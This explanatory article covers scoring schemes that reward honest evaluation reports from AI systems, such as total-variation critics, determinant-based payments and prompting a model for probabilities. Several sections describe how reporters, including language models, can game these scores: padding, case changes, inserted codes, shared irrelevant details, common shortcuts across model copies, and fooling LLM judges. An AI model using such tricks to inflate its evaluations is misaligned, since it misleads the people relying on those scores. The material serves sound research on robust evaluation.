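Suppose a peer rates 100 summaries on a ten-point scale and uses all ten ratings equally often. An honest reviewer that can only tell good summaries from bad ones has 0.193 nats of mutual information with the peer's ratings, and the plug-in estimate averages about 0.24. A reviewer that ignores the summaries and picks ratings at random has zero mutual information with them, but its plug-in estimate averages about 0.48, so the scheme would score it about twice as high as the honest reviewer.

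In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a general limit on this effect. If the average score is always within ε of the true information, however a reporter changes its text, a distortion can raise the average score by at most 2ε. The worst case is an honest score that is ε too low and a distorted score that is ε too high. With ε = 0.1 nats, the limit would be 0.2 nats, which is useless for the two reviewers because even a completely uninformative report loses only 0.193 nats. An error that is the same for every report cancels out and does no harm. Xu and colleagues caution that ε must also cover manipulated texts, which may look unlike anything the estimator normally handles.

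### Total variation and a yes-or-no critic

One solution is to replace Shannon's measure with total variation. A critic decides whether two reports describe the same source, and the estimate is the critic's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. For the two reviewers, the rule "the verdicts match" gives the exact value, 0.30. A worse critic gives a lower value on average, so the estimate from any critic chosen in advance is, on average, a lower bound on the exact value.

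Each decision is scored 0 or 1, so the margin of error does not depend on the length of the reports. With 1,000 true pairs and 1,000 separately drawn shuffled pairs, the margin is 0.07 at 99% confidence. At that confidence, an estimate of 0.30 means the total variation is at least 0.23.

Zachary Robertson and Sanmi Koyejo, in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, explain why this is possible when large amounts of Shannon information cannot be certified. They consider measures of the form

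average over shuffled pairs of f(r)

where r is the probability of a pair under the true distribution divided by its probability under shuffling, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Shannon information uses f(r) = r ln r, and total variation uses f(r) = ½|r − 1|. Extending the limit of McAllester and Stratos, they prove that a certified lower bound from N samples almost never exceeds

f(m)/m + (1 − 1/m) f(0), with m = 2kN²

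where k sets the chance of an exception. This is the information between a variable with m equally likely values and an exact copy of it. For Shannon information the ceiling is ln m, which grows only as the logarithm of N. For total variation it is 1 − 1/m, while the largest possible value is 1. With N = 1,000 and k = 74, the Shannon ceiling is 18.8 nats, and the total-variation ceiling is less than a hundred-millionth below the maximum.

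Total variation is easy to certify partly because it barely changes once the amount of information is large. A variable with 1,000 equally likely values and its exact copy have a total variation of 0.999 and Shannon information of 6.9 nats. With a million values, these become 0.999999 and 13.8 nats.

### Tests with language models

Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on two translation datasets, seven summarisation datasets and one dataset of scientific peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote responses using about 30 strategies, some faithful and others deliberately distorted or lazy. The same model was also the critic. It was given two responses and rated how strong the evidence was that they had the same source. The researchers checked whether pairs of faithful responses scored higher than pairs of one faithful and one distorted or lazy response.

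The critic's AUC averaged 0.73 across the ten domains. It was between 0.70 and 0.77 in nine of them and 0.54 for peer reviews. The same model averaged 0.66 when used to judge quality, even though it could see the source and the researchers combined many of its comparisons into each score. A difference of entropies, calculated from another model's log-probabilities, averaged 0.67.

They then altered the responses in four ways, but only in one domain, summaries of Reddit posts:

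| Alteration | Total-variation critic | Judge with source | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Changing the case of every fifth letter | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Changing the format | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Adding padding | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Inserting short codes | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The critic scored higher than the judge throughout, at 0.71 to 0.76 compared with 0.54 to 0.67. But both lost about 0.04 on average, so most of the critic's advantage existed before the attacks. A judge without access to the source scored close to chance, at 0.46 to 0.51.

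The alterations also raised the critic's scores. Changing the case of letters raised the average score by 0.07, although it adds no information. By the data-processing inequality, such a change cannot increase the true total variation, so the critic's error must have been at least 0.035 on either the original or the altered texts. The incentive guarantee therefore holds only approximately when the critic is a real language model.

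Reporters can be ranked without comparing every pair. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* used a third of the scores to rank 30 reporters on medical summaries, and the result had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the full ranking.

### The determinant of a small table

When reports have only a few possible values, a payment can be exactly unbiased. For two values, the determinant of the table is the product of the two agreement probabilities minus the product of the two disagreement probabilities. The determinant is zero if and only if the verdicts are independent. For the two reviewers, it is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15.

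Yuqing Kong proposed paying for the square of the determinant in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019). This was the first scheme to make honesty a best choice, whatever the peer does, with a fixed number of tasks. If a reviewer changes "accurate" to "inaccurate" with probability a, and the reverse with probability b, the determinant is multiplied by 1 − a − b. This factor lies between −1 and 1, so the square cannot increase. For example, if a and b are both 0.1, a determinant of 0.15 falls to 0.12.

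Two tasks give an unbiased estimate of the determinant. The estimate is 1 if both reviewers answer "accurate" on the first task and "inaccurate" on the second. It is −1 if the first reviewer answers "accurate" and then "inaccurate" while the second reviewer answers "inaccurate" and then "accurate". Otherwise it is 0. Multiplying this estimate by one computed the same way from two more tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the determinant's square.

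Aznag and colleagues found the payment with the lowest variance for four tasks, scaled so that its average is 16 times the squared determinant and never exceeds 1:

| Verdicts on the four tasks | Payment |
|---|---|
| Two agreements on "accurate" and two on "inaccurate" | 8/3 |
| Two disagreements of each kind | 8/3 |
| One of each of the four combinations | −4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The two honest reviewers receive nothing 81% of the time. Their payment averages 0.36, with a standard deviation of 1.02. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average takes about 3,200 tasks split into separate groups of four, or about 700 with a formula from the same paper that uses all the tasks together.

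Aznag and colleagues also prove that at least four tasks are needed. As in Paninski's proof, the average payment is a polynomial in the table's probabilities, and with k tasks its degree is at most k. For two-valued reports, a polynomial that is zero for all independent reports must have the determinant as a factor. If it is also never negative, it must have the squared determinant as a factor, which has degree four. With three tasks or fewer, the only such measure is therefore zero everywhere. With four or five tasks, the only nonzero measure is the squared determinant, apart from scaling. With six or more, there are others.

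### Larger sets of answers

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends these results to more possible answers. With n possible answers on each side, any unbiased measure that obeys the data-processing inequality and isn't zero everywhere needs at least 2n tasks. There are 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, so such a measure would need at least 2 × 10⁹⁴ tasks, which is impossible in practice.

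The original determinant scheme is difficult to use even with ten categories. It splits the tasks into two halves, tabulates the reviewers' answers in each half as a matrix of counts, and multiplies the two determinants. With the minimum of 20 tasks, the payment can differ from zero only if the answers in each half include all ten categories. For two reviewers that always agree and use all categories equally often, this happens about once in 7.6 million attempts.

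The determinant can also miss a real connection. In an example from Kong, two reporters each have three possible answers, and the joint probabilities, in eighteenths, are:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| X = 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| X = 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The reports have 0.058 nats of mutual information and a total variation of 0.11. But the third row is the average of the other two, so the determinant is zero and an honest reporter would earn nothing on average.

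Under any scheme that meets these requirements with a fixed number of tasks, a reporter with more possible answers than its peer must earn zero on average. This affects a reviewer that gives one to five stars while its peer answers yes or no. The developer could merge the star ratings into two categories, but the reviewer might then gain by switching some ratings from one category to the other.

Kong also shows that if the data-processing requirement is dropped, the sum of the squared differences between the true table and the independent one can be used, which has an unbiased estimator from four tasks, whatever the number of answers. A payment based on it discourages reporters from swapping labels or ignoring the task, but not from every other distortion.

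### Fewer than three tasks on average

Aznag and colleagues also consider schemes in which the number of tasks varies. Their quadratic-score measure is how much one report improves a prediction of the other, using a standard score for probability forecasts. For the two reviewers, knowing one verdict changes the forecast for the other from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). The sum of squared probabilities rises from 0.50 to 0.68, so the measure is 0.18.

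An unbiased estimate starts with the reporter and the peer answering two tasks. If each repeats its own first answer on the second task, the reporter continues until it gives that answer again, and the payment is K − 1, where K is the number of additional tasks. Otherwise, the procedure stops and pays −1 if the peer's two answers match and 0 if they don't. The two reviewers need 2.68 tasks on average, and the average never exceeds three, however many possible answers there are.

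Once this scheme enters its last stage, a reporter can increase K and the payment indefinitely by continuing to avoid its first answer. A slower version pays an amount that doesn't depend on K and needs an average of n + 1 tasks for n possible answers. Both versions are designed to keep only one of the two reporters honest.

The average number of tasks is also a poor guide to a scheme's quality. Aznag and colleagues show that any scheme can average barely more than one task if it usually stops after the first and pays nothing, and otherwise multiplies the payment to compensate. This keeps the average payment the same but increases the variance of the payment.

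The determinant scheme is harder to game across tasks. Frongillo (2026) proves in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* that honesty remains a best choice even for a reporter that sees all the tasks before answering. This guarantee holds only if the reporter's peers treat every task the same way.

### When reporters want more than a high average

An unbiased score makes honesty best on average, which is enough only if reporters care about the average. Zhang and colleagues show how this can fail with a scheme that scores agreement as 1 divided by the answer's frequency, so agreement on rare answers scores higher. In the example with mostly good summaries, 88% of the verdicts are "accurate" and 12% are "inaccurate", so agreement scores 1.14 on "accurate" and 8.33 on "inaccurate". An honest reviewer averages 1.24, and one that always answers "inaccurate" averages 1.00. But the dishonest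 reviewer gets the top score 12% of the time, compared with 4% for the honest one, so lying is the better strategy if a developer rewards only top scores.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues describe turning each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. The overall chance of winning then depends only on the average score. In the four-task determinant scheme, payments range from −4/3 to 8/3. Rescaled to probabilities, they would give the two honest reviewers a 42% chance of winning, compared with 33% for a reviewer whose verdicts are random. However, the lottery adds noise, so it takes more tasks to tell good reporters from bad ones.

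### What the substitutes give up

Shannon information adds up over independent questions, and none of the substitutes does. Suppose the two reviewers answer two unrelated questions about each summary, both with the same table as before, and the scheme treats each pair of answers as one report:

| Measure | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon information | 0.193 nats | 0.385 nats |
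| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Determinant | 0.15 | 0.0005 |
| Quadratic-score measure | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The determinant's largest possible value shrinks quickly as the number of answers grows, so an auditor cannot use it to compare reports with different numbers of answers. Total variation is easier to interpret because it measures the critic's advantage over guessing. But neither measure has a unit such as the nat, which lets an auditor compare a report with a number of labels or the length of a message.

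Total variation also does not capture differences in the strength of evidence. Suppose half of a reviewer's verdicts are labeled "certain" and match the peer's 95% of the time, and the other half are labeled "tentative" and match 65% of the time. If the reviewer omits these labels, the Shannon information falls from 0.270 to 0.193 nats, but the total variation stays at 0.30. A reviewer scored by total variation therefore has no reason to report its confidence.

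### Asking a model for the probabilities

Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, keep Shannon's measure and ask a language model for the probabilities in words. They estimate the pointwise mutual information of a single pair, ln p(y|x) − ln p(y). Its average over all pairs is the mutual information. For example, 94% of people shown the word "shove" respond with "push", which makes up 0.05% of all responses, so the pair's pointwise mutual information is 7.5 nats.

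Given x and a short list of candidates for y, the model estimates p(y|x) by dividing 100% among the candidates and an extra option, "other". Without that option, the candidates' probabilities would have to add up to 100%, and the estimates would be too high. The model estimates the base rate p(y) in response to a separate prompt with a few examples.

On 500 pairs from each of three datasets, the rank correlation between Claude Sonnet 4's estimates and human data was 0.70 for word associations, 0.57 for emotions in Reddit comments, and 0.78 for whether one sentence follows from another. Base rates were the main difficulty in the first two datasets, where using the true base rates raised the correlations to 0.88 and 0.65. But ranking the pairs by the true base rates alone gave 0.86 and 0.77, so the model's estimates of p(y|x) added little for words and made the ranking worse for emotions.

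Averaging more samples would not fix this, because the error is mostly bias. When Woodrow and Piech asked directly for p(y|x) ten times on 50 word pairs, the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other but only about 0.43 with the human data.

The method may still be useful for ranking when there is too little data to train a critic. In a test with 100 programming students, it scored a teacher's summary of a student above a generic summary in 88% of comparisons using the code the teacher had seen, and in 74% using code the student wrote later. A score based on an 8-billion-parameter model's log-probabilities usually ranked the generic summary higher.

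### Resistance to manipulation and sensitivity to quality

Xu and colleagues compared several metrics on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They manipulated texts without adding content, for example by rephrasing them, adding filler or exaggerating opinions. A good metric's score should not rise after these changes. They also degraded texts by removing or corrupting content, which should lower the score.

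| Metric | Manipulations that raised the score, of 30 | Degradations missed, of 37 | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four model judges | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| Shannon information from log-probabilities | 7 | 5 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Total variation, whole reports | 0 | 15 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Total variation, statement by statement | 0 | 3 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

A metric that gave every text the same score would pass all 30 manipulation tests, so the perfect result for whole reports is less impressive than it looks. The new statement-level version is more convincing because it also detected most of the degradations. It splits a reference text into separate claims, asks a model whether the report supports each one, and then subtracts the result of the same procedure using a reference text for an unrelated task, so that a report doesn't benefit from generic content.

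The judges agreed best with human ratings but were easy to fool. On medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated superficial answers 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals. But the manipulations were fixed in advance, and Xu and colleagues recommend further tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score.

### Shared content that nobody wants

The main objection to all these schemes is that reports can share useless information. The data-processing inequality applies when a reporter alters what it already knows, but a reporter with access to the source can also add to its report. If two summarisers both quote a document's serial number, a critic can match their summaries perfectly, even if everything else in them is wrong. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* even instructs its critic to look for shared specific details.

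Reviewers can also score higher by judging the wrong thing. Suppose both reviewers answer "accurate" whenever a summary has more than 100 words, as half of them do. Their verdicts always agree, so the Shannon information rises from 0.193 to 0.693 nats, the total variation from 0.30 to 0.50 and the determinant from 0.15 to 0.25. Neither reviewer would gain by switching to word counts while the other stayed honest, but two copies of the same model might well adopt the same shortcut without communicating.

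Some of the published scores show that shared information does not always match quality. For news summaries, the critic's average score was 0.70 for faithful summaries, 0.64 for human-written ones and 0.62 for those with invented conspiracy theories. For peer reviews, deliberately low-effort ones scored 0.89 and human-written ones 0.82. The judge with access to the source did worse on the news summaries, scoring the human-written ones 0.23 and those with conspiracy theories 0.70.

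Robertson and Koyejo accept the objection. They say the score mainly indicates how much information a report preserves, and that its link with quality is an empirical finding in the domains they tested. Total variation limits how far useless overlap can raise a score, but they acknowledge that such overlap can still change the ranking. They did not test reporters that deliberately maximise overlap, but suggest countering them with task-specific rules, better critics and separate quality checks. They recommend using the score alongside expert judgment rather than as a ranking on its own.
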